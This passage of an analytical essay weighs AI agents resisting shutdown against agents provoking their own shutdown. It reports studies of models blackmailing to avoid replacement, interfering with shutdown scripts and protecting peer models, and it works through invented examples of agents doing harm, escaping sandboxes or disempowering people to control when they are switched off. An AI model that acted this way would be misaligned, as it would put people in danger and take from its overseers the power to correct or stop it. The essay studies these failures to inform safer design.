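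The scenario pushed the model hard in this direction. Fortune (2025) reported that the scenario left Opus 4 only two real options, blackmail or accepting its replacement, and that the testers had prompted it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions. The model might have taken a third option had it known of one, as an employee might.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a longer account of the same work, quotes some of the reasoning that models wrote before choosing blackmail. One model, whose goal was to serve American interests, argued that "being decommissioned would permanently end that capability", which is nearly the same as the coffee robot's argument. The model then called blackmail an ethical grey area and decided that the stakes justified it.

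According to Anthropic, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. The training method affects how to interpret that result. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of very similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well. Across three tests of this kind, that lowered the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its values lowered it to about 3%. They then got the same improvement from a dataset one twenty-eighth the size, in which the assistant advised users facing dilemmas but never faced one itself.

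According to the paper, training on scenarios close to the test can hide a problem without removing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such training and scored near zero on blackmail, but in situations far from the training examples it misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5. Avoiding this is especially important for resistance, because an agent that resists may already have a reason to hide it, and developers need tests that can still reveal it. Opus 4.5 and later models also did better on broader tests, so the improvement looks real, but the paper says that a score of 0% doesn't guarantee safety in situations nobody has tested.

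### Newer models, and models with company

More recent results depend heavily on the circumstances. The models in the *ShutdownMod* tests seldom disobeyed a stop order. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) reports a much higher rate in an assessment by the Beijing organisation Concordia AI. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in August 2026, interfered with its own shutdown in 40% of the relevant tests. DeepSeek paid for the assessment, though Concordia says the company had no say over the findings. These were scripted tests without added guardrails, so 40% isn't an estimate of how often the model would resist in normal use.

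*OpenAI曝出内部测试异常* (环球网, 2026), a Chinese news item relaying a report from the website Softonic, says that an OpenAI model planned to restart itself during internal testing after learning that it faced shutdown. This is a third-hand account of one case, so it deserves little weight.

AI models can also resist shutdown much more often when another model is present. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* describes tests of eight models on tasks that would lead to another model's shutdown. The experimenters only told the models about past dealings with the other model and never asked them to protect it, yet all eight sometimes did. Knowing about another model also made most of them protect themselves more. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that Gemini 3 Pro interfered with its own shutdown 31% of the time with a peer present and 1% without one.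 *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* found the same pattern in a separate experiment, where the rate rose from 1% to 43% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% for Gemini 3 Flash.

Unlike the models that objected secretly, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused to do the tasks, called them unethical and sometimes tried to persuade the user not to go ahead. An overseer can at least see an open refusal and overrule it, but trying to talk people out of a shutdown still makes the shutdown less likely.

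Dawn Song, who led the study of eight models, told Kahn that her team didn't know why a peer has this effect. Possible explanations range from role-playing to a real preference. Kahn also describes a Google DeepMind study in which scheming for self-preservation almost disappeared once the prompts stopped stressing how important the model's goal was. Song says that her prompts contained no such language. If so, the coffee robot's reason can't fully explain the resistance, because protecting another model did nothing for the task and often ruined it. The peer effect also means that a company could test an agent on its own, find that it hardly ever resists, and then deploy it alongside other agents where it resists much more.

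### Would a model resist if the stakes were catastrophic?

Thorstad doesn't dispute that some current models resist shutdown in some situations, or that some future ones probably will too unless developers prevent it, and he thinks other sceptics are unlikely to dispute this either. He doubts the further claim that future systems will probably resist shutdown when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's prospects. He gives four reasons why the maths experiment doesn't support that claim.

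One is that no model in the task was about to cause a catastrophe or any other serious harm. He adds elsewhere that a catastrophe would set back many of the goals an agent might have, so an agent that cared about human welfare would have a strong reason to let people stop it. The blackmail test partly answers this, since a model in that test was willing to harm somebody to stay on, though only in a fictional scenario.

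An agent's concern for human welfare is least likely to help when shutdown matters most, which is when the agent's actions would lead to catastrophe. An agent that foresaw the catastrophe and cared would usually change course without being switched off. The agents that still need stopping are mostly ones that don't foresee it or don't care, and to them the situation may look no more serious than a list of maths problems. This doesn't show that anyone will build such agents.

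Thorstad also objects that this is a single study of a single task, and that philosophers of science warn against drawing broad conclusions from one study. The peer experiments and the Concordia assessment now add other tasks and models, but they were also artificial, and the *ShutdownMod* results point the other way. I would not call the combined evidence strong, but the single-study objection is now much weaker.

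His third reason is that the resistance comes largely from Grok 4, which already has a poor safety record, and that most of the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. That is true when the instructions mention shutdown, but when they didn't, GPT-5 and o3 resisted about as often as Grok 4. How reassuring the low rates are also depends on how often people need the off switch and what happens when it fails. If a model resists 2% of the time and the occasions are independent, the chance that it resists at least once in 50 attempts is about 64%. The coffee robot's staff could just press the button again, but one failure may be enough to lose control of an agent that uses the extra time to make itself harder to stop.

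When Rajamanoharan and Nanda re-tested the models, clear instructions made the resistance go away. But people want an emergency stop partly in case an agent stops weighing its instructions as intended, and another instruction is least likely to work on such an agent. Putting "shutdown comes first" at the top of every agent's instructions may therefore not be enough. The models in these experiments did not have this fault, so their obedience shows little about how an agent that does would behave.

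## What is lost when an agent provokes its own shutdown?

A coffee robot that jams its off switch does no harm until something else goes wrong, but one that prefers to be off causes problems for its owners on the first morning, even if it has no other faults. In the mildest case, it rolls to the wall, presses its switch and stops. Nobody gets coffee, and somebody has to work out what happened and turn the robot back on. If it still prefers being off, it will do the same again a few minutes later.

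The café loses the value of the work the robot would have done before the restart, plus the trouble of restarting it. The café can even gain from the shutdown, whatever the robot's reason for stopping, if the milk has gone off and the robot is serving ten bad cups an hour. The owners also notice at once, so they can repair or replace the robot before they lose much.

An agent that can't easily reach its shutdown button may waste time looking for a way to reach it. Conitzer worries that an AI whose main goal is to be off would spend all its time on this and do little of its assigned work. He thinks this could happen if someone simply gave the goal to one of today's language models, but that designers could set things up so that the agent soon does better by giving up the search. Suppose the first hour of searching has a 10% chance of success, each later hour has half the chance of the hour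 before, and an hour of good work adds 4% to the chance that people will switch the agent off as a reward. The agent searches for two hours and then starts its job, because a third hour of searching offers only a 2.5% chance. If its surroundings change, though, it may be worth searching again.

### Stopping at a bad moment

A shutdown that loses a few hours' work does little harm only if it is safe to stop. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that has started constructing a building when it receives the shutdown signal. If it immediately stops controlling its heavy machinery, it may endanger people nearby. If it has to take down what it has built, parts of the agent must stay active for hours or days. They use the case to show how hard it is to define "shut down", but it also shows why the timing of a shutdown matters.

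Overseers who decide when to shut down an agent can make the shutdown safe first, for example by clearing a building site and having the crane put down its load. An agent that provokes its own shutdown has no particular reason to wait for that. It will act when the shutdown button is unguarded or when people are easiest to alarm, and alarmed people will press the button before taking these precautions.

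Companies that use AI agents already plan for losing them on a small scale. In IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*, Guy Bourgault of Concentrix, a technology services company, advises clients to audit an agent's last 60 days of activity before withdrawing it, find out which people and systems depend on it, plan its replacement and be ready to bring it back. Companies should also cancel its access keys, which attackers could otherwise use. An agent that provokes its own shutdown without warning leaves no time for this. But the advice comes from people who sell such services, and it doesn't show how much damage sudden stops have done.

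The damage could be far greater if a whole society relied on the system. Conitzer proposes putting an AI's shutdown button just outside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, that is deliberately weak enough for a dangerously capable AI to escape. He imagines an AI that at first doesn't escape and helps people with so many things that they become extremely dependent on it, possibly for their survival. Then one day it escapes and switches itself off. The longer it has worked without trouble, the more heavily people will rely on it and the more harm its shutdown will do.

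Conitzer thinks that people might be able to fall back on an older, slightly less capable AI that couldn't get out, if the damage from the shutdown isn't too immediate. But the newer AI may have got out because something in the world changed, such as a widely publicised discovery, and the older AIs might then be able to use the same discovery to get out too. He suggests using exits that an AI either finds right away or never finds, so that any AI that leaves does so before anybody depends on it. That seems sensible, although a designer can't easily know that a puzzle will stay unsolvable after the world has changed.

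### Doing harm in order to be stopped

The costs so far come from the agent being off, but an agent that can't reach its shutdown button can also do damage beforehand, to get people to turn it off. Soares and colleagues point out that this works because the button exists so that people can stop a system that behaves badly.

Suppose the coffee robot wants to be off but can't reach its switch. If it makes coffee as usual, it expects a 0.6 probability that the staff will switch it off, since they often do when the café is quiet. If it alarms them by splashing boiling water near the customers, it expects that probability to be 0.95. Being off is worth 10 to the robot and staying on is worth 0, so alarming the staff raises its expected value by (0.95 − 0.6) × 10 = 3.5. Even with no ill will toward the customers, the robot will splash the water unless it disvalues the splashing itself by more than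 3.5.

The staff can't tell whether the robot's arm is broken or the robot is trying to get itself switched off. Either way, the water will keep flying until somebody stops the robot, so they should press the switch. That is what the robot wanted. The incentive to misbehave comes from the overseers' sensible response, so telling them to be more careful won't remove it.

The staff could remove the robot's incentive to splash water by pressing the button no more often after an alarm than on an ordinary day. That would lower the probability of a press after an alarm from 0.95 to 0.6. But the staff would then leave a dangerous robot running in 40% of cases instead of 5%, including some robots whose arms really were broken. Ignoring bad behaviour gives up the safeguard the button was meant to provide.

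Ignoring only the minor incidents can make things worse. Suppose the robot can also spill milk, which lowers its payoff by 0.5, whereas splashing boiling water lowers it by 2. At first the staff press the shutdown button with probability 0.95 after either. Then they get tired of switching the robot off over spilled milk and start treating a day with a spill like any other day.

| What the robot does | Expected value to the robot if staff respond to both | Expected value to the robot if staff ignore spilled milk |
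|---|---|---|
| Makes coffee | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Spills milk | **9.0** | 5.5 |
| Splashes boiling water | 7.5 | **7.5** |

The robot spills milk when the staff respond to every problem, but splashes boiling water when they ignore small ones, because then only serious harm gets them to press the off button. These numbers are made up, and a robot with a weaker preference for being off would make coffee. But a capable agent can use any rule about when to press the button to work out how much harm it needs to do.

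The staff could instead refuse to switch the robot off only when they think it is misbehaving on purpose. But they would need to tell a provocation from a fault, and a capable agent that knew this would imitate a fault. They could also make a robot that does its work as likely to be switched off as one that misbehaves, but then they would have to switch off a good robot 95% of the time, whether or not they wanted more coffee. Goldstein and Robinson's plan to offer shutdown in return for finished work is a more practical version of this idea.

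Under Soares and colleagues' mixed utility function, punishing the misbehaviour through the robot's normal goal would help little. A penalty of 10 for splashing water would apply only in the 5% of cases when nobody presses the button, so it would lower the robot's utility by 0.5 on average.

Some attempts to remove an agent's preference about shutdown can also lead to deliberate harm. Soares and colleagues examine a form of utility indifference in which an agent expects the same value whether or not its shutdown button is pressed. The agent can raise its score by arranging for the button to be pressed when things go badly, so that only good outcomes count toward the value it expects when nobody presses it. If the agent can't reach the button, they write, it may commit itself in advance to destructive acts whenever something disappoints it, so that its programmers will shut it down. An agent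 with an ordinary job could therefore turn destructive after a setback, although it has no general wish to be shut down.

Goldstein and Robinson accept that an agent might try to get itself shut down by behaving in the most annoying or dangerous ways it could find, or by using newly learned hacking skills to scare people. They think designers can deal with this by making work a better route to shutdown than misbehaviour. The argument from Soares and colleagues doesn't rule out this solution, since it shows only that an agent will do harm if harm is its best available way of getting people to shut it down.

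### When a press stops being a warning

People also learn from shutdowns. If the staff at one café have to switch off their robot, the manufacturer may inspect it for a fault and warn other cafés. Provoked shutdowns make this learning harder.

Suppose a company runs 2,000 robots, of which 100 have a dangerous fault. Overseers stop 95 of the faulty robots, and by mistake they also stop 5% of the 1,900 sound ones, which is another 95. Half of the stopped robots are then faulty, so it is well worth inspecting each one. Now suppose that 380 of the sound robots want to be off and alarm people to bring it about. With probability 0.95 for each, overseers stop 361 of them, along with 76 of the other sound robots. The stopped robots now number 532, and only 95 of them, or about 18%, have the dangerous fault. (Wanting to be off is of course a fault too, but a different one.)

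If inspectors find nothing wrong with four out of five robots that provoke their own shutdown, they may stop looking carefully, and overseers may hesitate to press the shutdown button. Faulty robots would then run for longer, even though none had resisted shutdown. Similarly, when people set off a fire alarm for fun, others may respond more slowly to a real fire.

This loss of information matters most to people who use shutdown as a detector. Goldstein and Robinson describe keeping the shutdown button in a safe that an AI can open only by breaking cryptographic codes. If a shutdown-seeking AI learns to hack, it opens the safe and shuts down, and its developers find out that it can hack. But if it can also get shut down by upsetting its users, the developers can no longer tell from a shutdown alone whether it could open the safe. They lose most when they know only that the AI shut down, because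 a record of what happened would let them distinguish a forced safe from an angry user pressing the button.

Conitzer argues that if people respond to a shutdown by immediately restarting the AI and making it harder to get out, the original failsafe becomes pointless. He would consider a restart only after people had studied the event and learned something that made them comfortable proceeding. Developers who have seen dozens of provoked shutdowns will be tempted to skip that study. If the next shutdown happens because the AI has gained a dangerous ability, they may treat the warning as another nuisance to remove.

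### Destructive routes to being off

An agent that wants to be off may not need its overseers to shut it down. Conitzer's simplest example is an AI that shuts itself down by blowing up the world, and Goldstein and Robinson mention one with access to a bomb that would destroy it and a large part of the population. In the café, the robot could burn the building down. If the agent cares only about being off, its goal gives it no reason to prefer pressing a button to starting a fire.

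These cases are unlikely for an agent that just wants its own program to stop, since it would presumably use a working button if one were in reach, which is quicker and more certain. An agent with an unusual idea of what counts as being off is different. Companies run many copies of one model at the same time, and if an agent considers all the copies to be itself, pressing the button on one leaves most of it running. Goldstein and Robinson, who credit an anonymous reviewer with the point, call this a particularly dangerous view for an AI to have, because such an AI might try to destroy the whole world to ensure no copy survived. They also worry that training might produce an agent that wants to shut down as many times as possible, which would have reason to keep people restarting it.

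An agent might also do harm before triggering its shutdown, to make sure the shutdown works. Conitzer suggests that it might create other powerful AIs to check that it has really shut down, or delay the attempt while it changes the world to suit its plan. The worry is strongest if the agent thinks it will get only one chance. Goldstein and Robinson consider an AI that fears people would block any second attempt and so tries to disempower humanity first. They reply that this would be riskier for the AI than a reasonable attempt at shutdown, since people might stop it. People who noticed what it was doing could also let it shut down.

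Letting the AI shut down would probably be the right decision at that moment. It would also repeat the response to the boiling water on a larger scale, by teaching the next such agent that threatening people works. How much that matters depends on whether the AI's successors know what happened and still find it hard to reach the button honestly.

Conitzer also gives a stranger reason why an AI might try to bring about shutdowns other than its own. If many similar AIs all want to be off, one of them might help the others shut down before shutting itself down, even though helping them does nothing to cause its own shutdown. It would reason that similar AIs tend to make similar choices, so if it helps the others, they are probably helping it. Evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best evidence of a good outcome, may recommend this, but causal decision theory,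 which counts only an action's effects, does not. Conitzer suggests that it might be enough for designers to specify the goal as shutting down without help from other AIs.

Conitzer admits that such reasoning may seem fanciful and doesn't expect it from today's AI. He finds little comfort in this, because the systems people would most need to stop are the ones capable of such reasoning. His examples, like those of Goldstein and Robinson, are possibilities rather than predictions, and nobody has estimated their probability. They do show that giving an agent the goal of shutting down can be harmful unless designers also manage to specify how it should do so.

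### Have language models tried to end their own runs?

Some evidence suggests that language models will stop when given the chance. Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025), in *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, gave models three ways to leave a conversation: a tool they could call, a phrase they could write, or a direct question about whether they wanted to leave. They tested three open-weight models on real conversations between people and earlier chatbots, and the models left 0.28% to 32% of the conversations, depending on the model and the method.

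The higher figures are probably too high. The models were continuing conversations that other models had begun, which may raise the rate up to fourfold, and the direct question produced many false positives. After correcting for both, Ensign and colleagues put the range at 0.06% to 7%. They also tested a wider set of models on 1,630 requests they had written, most of them harmful. The median rate of leaving was 1.7% for OpenAI's models, 2.2% for Anthropic's and 3.9% for models with public weights.

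In up to 13% of the real conversations, a model left even though it would not otherwise have refused the request. After jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, two of Alibaba's Qwen models left without refusing in up to 34% of cases, compared with 0% to 2% before. One Qwen model also left after a user correctly pointed out a mistake, apparently because it no longer judged itself able to give accurate information.

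These results suggest that some models sometimes prefer stopping to continuing, which would be a positive lean. But the requests that led a model to stop varied a good deal with the method of asking, so the preference may not be very stable. The models also only used an exit that the experimenters had given them, without having to persuade or alarm anybody, and ending one conversation doesn't shut the model down elsewhere.

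In 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 the ability to end conversations in ordinary use, with conditions. The model should do so only as a last resort, after many attempts to redirect the conversation and a clear warning, and never when the user may be in a mental health crisis or at risk of violence. The last condition matters because a model that leaves at the wrong moment can hurt someone who relies on it. Ensign and colleagues found that models left conversations about mental health and even writer's block. Users also complained that Microsoft's Bing chatbot ended conversations too often.

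Stopping can also be what people want. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) tested twelve models on simulated tasks with tools. Some prompts didn't mention quitting, some allowed the model to quit whenever it wanted, and some made it responsible for quitting if it saw a risk. The paper reports that agents are safer when they quit selectively. An agent that follows instructions to stop when a task looks dangerous is carrying out its overseers' decision, which is very different from provoking its own shutdown.

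*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five copies of a simulated town, each with ten AI agents who lived there for 15 days and governed themselves by voting. Proposals needed 70% approval and could include permanently deleting an agent. According to *EMERGENCE WORLD*, an account by the developer, Emergence AI, an agent called Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal after its relationships and the town's government had broken down. It wrote in its diary that this was "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence".

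Mira did act to bring about its own end, which makes this the closest case to provoking shutdown. But Mira did so by voting in a procedure it was entitled to use, and no human overseer was involved. ThePrint, an Indian news site, quotes a report in The Guardian that the other agents had drafted the "agent removal act" themselves because they were so concerned about behaviour in the town. Mira was also only one agent playing a character, and the company says it isn't making causal claims about the underlying models.

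According to the same account, Mira had tested whether posts on the town's billboard could manipulate the people running the simulation. Mira also voted for its own deletion, so its behavior included two elements of provocation. Emergence AI doesn't report that Mira ever combined them by trying to get the operators to delete it.

Some agents fail to keep themselves running. In the town whose agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, all ten died within seven days because they didn't do what earned them energy. *Agents of Chaos*, a report on researchers' attempts to make AI agents fail, describes agents that removed their own ability to act while failing at what they had set out to do. Nothing suggests that either group was trying to shut itself down, but to an observer, failures like these could look much like deliberate shutdowns.

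None of these studies measures provocation directly, and a search that was not exhaustive found no others that do. The maths experiment used to test for resistance could be adapted to test for provocation. The experimenters would give a model a reason to prefer being off, such as a higher score for a run that ends early, but no way to end the run on its own. An overseer would stop the run if the model's answers looked alarming. If the model gave more alarming answers than an identical model not offered the higher score, and did so only when it knew the overseer was watching, that would be good evidence of provocation. The experimenters would also make the overseer harder to alarm, to learn how much harm the model would do.

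## Which failure is worse, and when does the ranking change?

Nobody has measured provocation, so nobody can rank the two failures by comparing the damage each has done. The ranking has to come from working out what an agent would do under each incentive. Resisting shutdown is worse if the agent can easily reach a working shutdown button and nobody depends on the agent. If the button is out of reach, or people can't manage without the agent, provoking shutdown can be just as bad or worse.

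### What happens when the agent succeeds

Once an agent has provoked its own shutdown, its other faults do no further damage. If it instead succeeds in resisting shutdown, it keeps running with those faults, and people have one fewer way to stop it.

The difference in danger between the two failures grows as agents become more capable. Greater skill helps a coffee robot whose goal is to be off reach the switch sooner, which ends the nuisance, but it keeps a robot whose goal is to stay on running longer. Goldstein and Robinson base their proposal on this difference. They argue that if an agent with the goal of being off escapes human control, it will use its freedom to shut down, and so will stop being a threat at about the moment it would have become one.

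People can also study a stopped system, change it and turn it back on. This weakens the argument that the two failures are equally bad because both take the decision about shutdown away from the overseers. An owner can restart a robot that switched itself off, losing only a few minutes of its work, but can't get the decision back by pressing a switch the robot has jammed. This holds only for shutdowns that people can reverse. Restarting a crane doesn't help anyone injured when the shutdown made it drop its load, and an agent trying to stay off might erase its own backups first.

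Successful resistance to shutdown won't necessarily end badly. Conitzer allows that an AI more powerful than its makers intended might turn out to be good for people if it kept running. But people couldn't know this beforehand, so his case for a shutdown goal assumes that they want any AI off if its abilities make them uncomfortable, even if that means missing a lucky outcome.

### Why being off puts an end to precautions

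Goldstein and Robinson also argue that wanting to be off is safer than most other goals because of what agents do after they reach a goal. They call the danger entrenchment, which means pursuing a harmless goal to harmful extremes. It follows from three assumptions:

- The agent maximises expected utility.
- It is never completely certain of anything that could have turned out otherwise.
- It values only having at least reached its goal.

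Suppose an agent's goal is to make at least a thousand paperclips. It makes them and counts them, but it may have miscounted, so it makes more. After a million paperclips it is 99.999% sure that it has succeeded, but the remaining doubt still lowers its expected utility. Since it values nothing else, any effort that reduces the doubt is worthwhile, so it keeps using up resources until it is competing with people for them. If its designers ask for exactly a thousand paperclips, it has no reason to make extra ones, but it can still recount them forever. A deadline works better, although an agent unsure of the date might carry on past it.

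An agent has to be running to do this checking, so entrenchment also gives it a reason to resist shutdown even after its job is done.

Shutting down differs from making paperclips as a goal in two ways. First, an agent can't take precautions after it shuts down, so it would have to take them all beforehand. Second, it is hard for an agent to be wrong about whether it has shut down. An agent can falsely believe that it has made a thousand paperclips, but Descartes argued that anything that thinks can be certain that it exists. If shutting down means ceasing to exist, an agent that is still thinking can be certain that it hasn't shut down.

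The exception is an agent that takes precautions before it shuts down, such as the one that disempowers humanity first. Whether an ordinary attempt would serve it better, as Goldstein and Robinson claim, depends on the odds. Suppose pressing the button now gives the agent a 95% chance of staying off for good. Spending a week weakening people's ability to interfere would raise this to 99%, but with a 10% risk that people discover the plan and stop it. Preparing then gives a 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%, chance of staying off, so the agent does better to press the button now. If the risk of discovery is only 2%, preparing gives a 97% chance, so the agent prepares. If the button worked 99.5% of the time, the agent would have no reason to prepare in either case.

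The odds change if people respond to such a plan by letting the agent shut down, as Goldstein and Robinson also suggest. An agent that expects this loses nothing by being caught, because it gets switched off anyway. If a shutdown by alarmed people is as reliable as pressing the button, preparing with a 10% risk of discovery now gives 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.99, or 98.6%, so the agent prepares.

The point about Descartes covers only whether the agent is off now. An agent that wants to stay off also has to predict what people will do later. If it is never completely certain of anything, it gives some probability to somebody restarting it, so it has a reason to prevent that. Easy restarts limit what people lose from a provoked shutdown, but they also give this agent a reason to do damage before it is switched off. The entrenchment argument is therefore strongest for an agent that wants to be switched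 off once, doesn't care what happens afterwards, and has a reliable button.

### Threats that shutdown can't deter

Overseers can turn an agent off as a last resort, but the threat of shutdown only deters an agent that wants to stay on. It gives such an agent a reason to behave, or at least to appear to, while an agent that wants to be off may misbehave to get switched off.

However, threats from an agent that wants to be shut down are easier to end than threats from one that resists. When Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional employee to stay on, giving in would have left him depending on the model to keep its side of the bargain. If the coffee robot threatens to splash customers until somebody switches it off, switching it off grants its demand and removes the danger. So people can end provocation more reliably than resistance, but they can't discourage it in the same way. Being able to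 end it quickly matters more if the agent starts with a threat or a small spill, and helps little if it starts by poisoning the milk.

### The lottery winner and the lottery loser

The same agent can resist shutdown or provoke it as its prospects change, although the comparison so far has treated resisting and provoking agents as separate kinds. In Soares and colleagues' lottery example, the agent that has a reason to resist shutdown after winning would have a reason to provoke it after losing.

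Suppose the coffee robot gets 10 for shutting down and expects 10 from a normal day's work, so its lean is zero. It then spends half its budget on a lottery ticket. It has a 1 in 11 chance of winning, which would make carrying on worth 60. If it loses, carrying on will be worth 5. The average is still 10, so the robot remains indifferent about shutdown before the draw. After the draw, it will probably have a lean of +5, which gives it a weak incentive to provoke shutdown, but it may have a lean of −50, which gives it a strong incentive to resist. A lean that is zero on average can therefore still lead to either failure.

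Being able to provoke shutdown also makes the ticket more attractive to the robot. If it can press its own button after losing, it gets 10 instead of 5, and the gamble is worth (60 + 10 × 10) / 11, or about 14.5, compared with 10 for a normal day. Shutdown insures the robot against losing, while its owners pay for the ticket. This harm is easy to overlook because it comes from the risks the agent takes when it expects to be able to leave afterwards.

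Resistance is likely to appear at a worse time than provocation. The programmers' first statement of the agent's goal may contain mistakes, so an outcome that is good by the agent's measure can be bad for people. If the coffee robot discovers that an empty cup counts as a delivery, its prospects improve sharply and its lean turns strongly negative, just when the staff want to switch it off. Provocation tends to come when the agent's work is going badly by its own measure. That is sometimes a good time to stop, but not if the work is going badly because people need more help than usual.

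An agent meant to want shutdown may end up resisting it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes how this could happen in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from numerical rewards. Suppose that people want the agent to shut down. Steps towards shutdown are then valuable only because of where they lead. If the agent learns to treat each step as rewarding in itself, it can collect these rewards indefinitely, as long as it never shuts down. The coffee robot would keep rolling towards its switch, backing away and rolling towards it again.

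Conitzer describes a similar problem with instructions, in which an AI's primary goal is to shut down quickly and its second goal applies only if it can't. If earlier training has taught the AI to complete every objective it receives, it might postpone its shutdown until it has achieved the second goal as well as possible, making major changes to the world along the way.

Goldstein and Robinson concede that even an agent that reliably wants to be off might oppose attempts to remove that goal, because without it the agent would be less likely to shut down. They think such an agent would be safe anyway, since people could still turn it off. But it can be hard to repair, at least while it is running.

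### Which way should a designer err?

If designers can't make the lean exactly zero, they have to choose whether the agent leans toward resisting shutdown or toward provoking it. The calculation below is an original illustration with invented numbers.

A designer aims for a lean of *b*, but training is imprecise, so the actual lean is *b* plus a normally distributed random error with standard deviation σ. The harm to people is proportional to the size of the lean. Each unit of lean does harm *R* if the lean is negative and the agent resists shutdown, and *P* if it is positive and the agent provokes shutdown.

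Consider raising *b* slightly. In the cases where the agent would resist, this reduces the cost at rate *R*. In the cases where it would provoke, it increases the cost at rate *P*. Write Φ(*x*) for the probability that a normal error is less than *x* standard deviations above its average. The agent then provokes with probability Φ(*b*/σ) and resists with probability 1 − Φ(*b*/σ). At the best value of *b*, the gain and the loss balance:

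*R* × (1 − Φ(*b*/σ)) = *P* × Φ(*b*/σ)

which rearranges to

Φ(*b*/σ) = *R* / (*R* + *P*)

By the same calculation, a shopkeeper who loses more money by running out of newspapers than by having some left over should order more than the average demand.

In the table, σ is 1 and the cheaper failure costs 1 per unit of lean.

| Cost of resisting to cost of provoking | Best lean to aim for | Chance that the agent resists | Average cost when aiming for zero | Average cost when aiming for the best lean |
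|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 9 to 1 | 1.28σ | 10% | 3.99 | 1.75 |
| 99 to 1 | 2.33σ | 1% | 39.89 | 2.67 |
| 1 to 9 | −1.28σ | 90% | 3.99 | 1.75 |

If resisting is nine times as harmful as provoking, a designer who treats the two failures equally and aims for zero causes more than twice as much expected harm as one who aims for a moderate preference for being off. Precision helps whatever the ratio, because halving σ halves every expected harm in the table.

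If designers aim for 1.28σ, nine agents in ten will want to be off. Most will want it only mildly, and the mildest preferences will do no harm if the agent loses something by interfering. But the calculation holds only if people use the agent they have designed. Conitzer worries that a company might reject a shutdown goal just to avoid losing the little effort its AI would spend looking for a way to be shut down. If the company then deploys an agent that resists shutdown, the better design does not make its customers any safer.

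The error may also not average zero, because ordinary training could unintentionally push agents towards staying on. Conitzer cites an experiment in which agents trained to be curious learned to avoid dying in computer games. Death only sent them back to the start, which was no longer new to them. If training lowers the lean by σ on average, the designer in the 9 to 1 case should aim for 2.28σ.

Thorstad examines a theoretical argument by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar for a bias against shutdown. It assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training, and that training leaves rewards in unfamiliar situations completely open. In an unfamiliar situation, the agent can shut down or move to other states, some of which it can revisit repeatedly. Take any reward function that makes shutting down the best choice, and swap the reward for being off with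 the reward for one of the revisitable states. Under the new function, shutting down is no longer best if the agent is patient enough. Nine revisitable states allow nine such swaps, so no more than about one reward function in ten makes shutting down the best choice.

Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these reward functions are equally likely. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never come across one, because it has learned something general about theft. In the same way, an agent might learn from familiar cases to honour shutdown requests in new ones. This is a good objection to using the argument as a forecast, and it means that the size and even the direction of the bias have to be measured in each system.

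### When the agent can't reach its button

The calculation used a fixed number for *P*, the harm from provoking shutdown, but *P* depends heavily on how the agent can get itself shut down. If the coffee robot can press its own switch, the loss is a few cups of coffee. If it can't, it may start splashing boiling water to make someone else press it.

Let *q* be the probability that the agent can reach its button. Suppose that provoking causes a loss of 1 per unit of lean if the agent can reach the button and 30 if it can't, because it then does harm in order to alarm people into shutting it down. The average loss from provoking, *P*, is *q* + 30 × (1 − *q*). The loss from resisting is still 9.

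| Chance that the agent can reach its button | Average cost of provoking, *P* | Best lean to aim for |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1.28σ |
| 90% | 3.9 | 0.52σ |
| 50% | 15.5 | −0.34σ |
| 0% | 30 | −0.74σ |

Provoking shutdown becomes the worse failure when the chance of reaching the button falls below about 72%. The designer then does better to err towards an agent that prefers to stay on, instead of one that prefers to be shut down.

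The danger is greatest when people change the off switch after they have designed the agent. A designer who expects the robot to have easy access to its switch aims for 1.28σ, which gives an average loss of 1.75. If the café owner then locks the switch because the robot keeps turning itself off, the average loss rises to about 40. The lock turns the less harmful failure into the more harmful one, even though it looks like a minor repair. The owner would do much better to have the robot retrained, or to leave the switch unlocked and put up with the interruptions.

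These figures depend on a guess of 30 for the harm an agent does by provoking shutdown when it has no button. An agent with a strong aversion to harming people would do much less harm, perhaps little more than one with a button, and the best lean would then stay positive even behind a lock. Designers therefore need to know what an agent is willing to do to get itself shut down, as well as how much it wants to be off.

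### Conditions that decide the ranking

Being able to shut an agent down matters most when the agent is otherwise willing to do harm. When people depend on the agent, the harm from a sudden stop matters too. For example, an AI that runs a city's water supply might be certain to provoke its shutdown, or it might be impossible to stop. Suppose a sudden stop does 100 units of harm, and a serious fault that nobody can stop does 10,000 but has only a 0.5% chance of happening. The unstoppable version then does 50 units of harm on average, so provoking shutdown is twice as bad as resisting it. If the city keeps its old control system ready and a sudden stop does only 5 units of harm, resisting is ten times as bad as provoking. If the city has no backup but the chance of a serious fault is 5%, resisting is five times as bad.

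Resisting shutdown is worse than provoking it when a system is untested, because the chance of a serious fault is high and few people rely on the system yet. It is also worse when the agent can stop quickly without leaving dangerous work half finished, and when overseers investigate a shutdown before restarting. Provoking shutdown becomes worse if the system is reliable but hard to replace, if a safe stop needs preparation, or if the agent would take drastic precautions before shutting down. Restarting the agent automatically keeps each interruption short, but it may also give an agent that wants to stay off a reason to do something more destructive next time.

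High stakes alone don't determine which failure is worse. People urgently need to be able to stop an agent that could cause a catastrophe, which is why Thorstad sees nothing obviously wrong with such an agent encouraging its own shutdown. He also makes his requirements depend on the circumstances, because he thinks different circumstances may call for different shutdown behaviour. But people could come to depend on an AI for their survival, and then shutting it down could itself be catastrophic.

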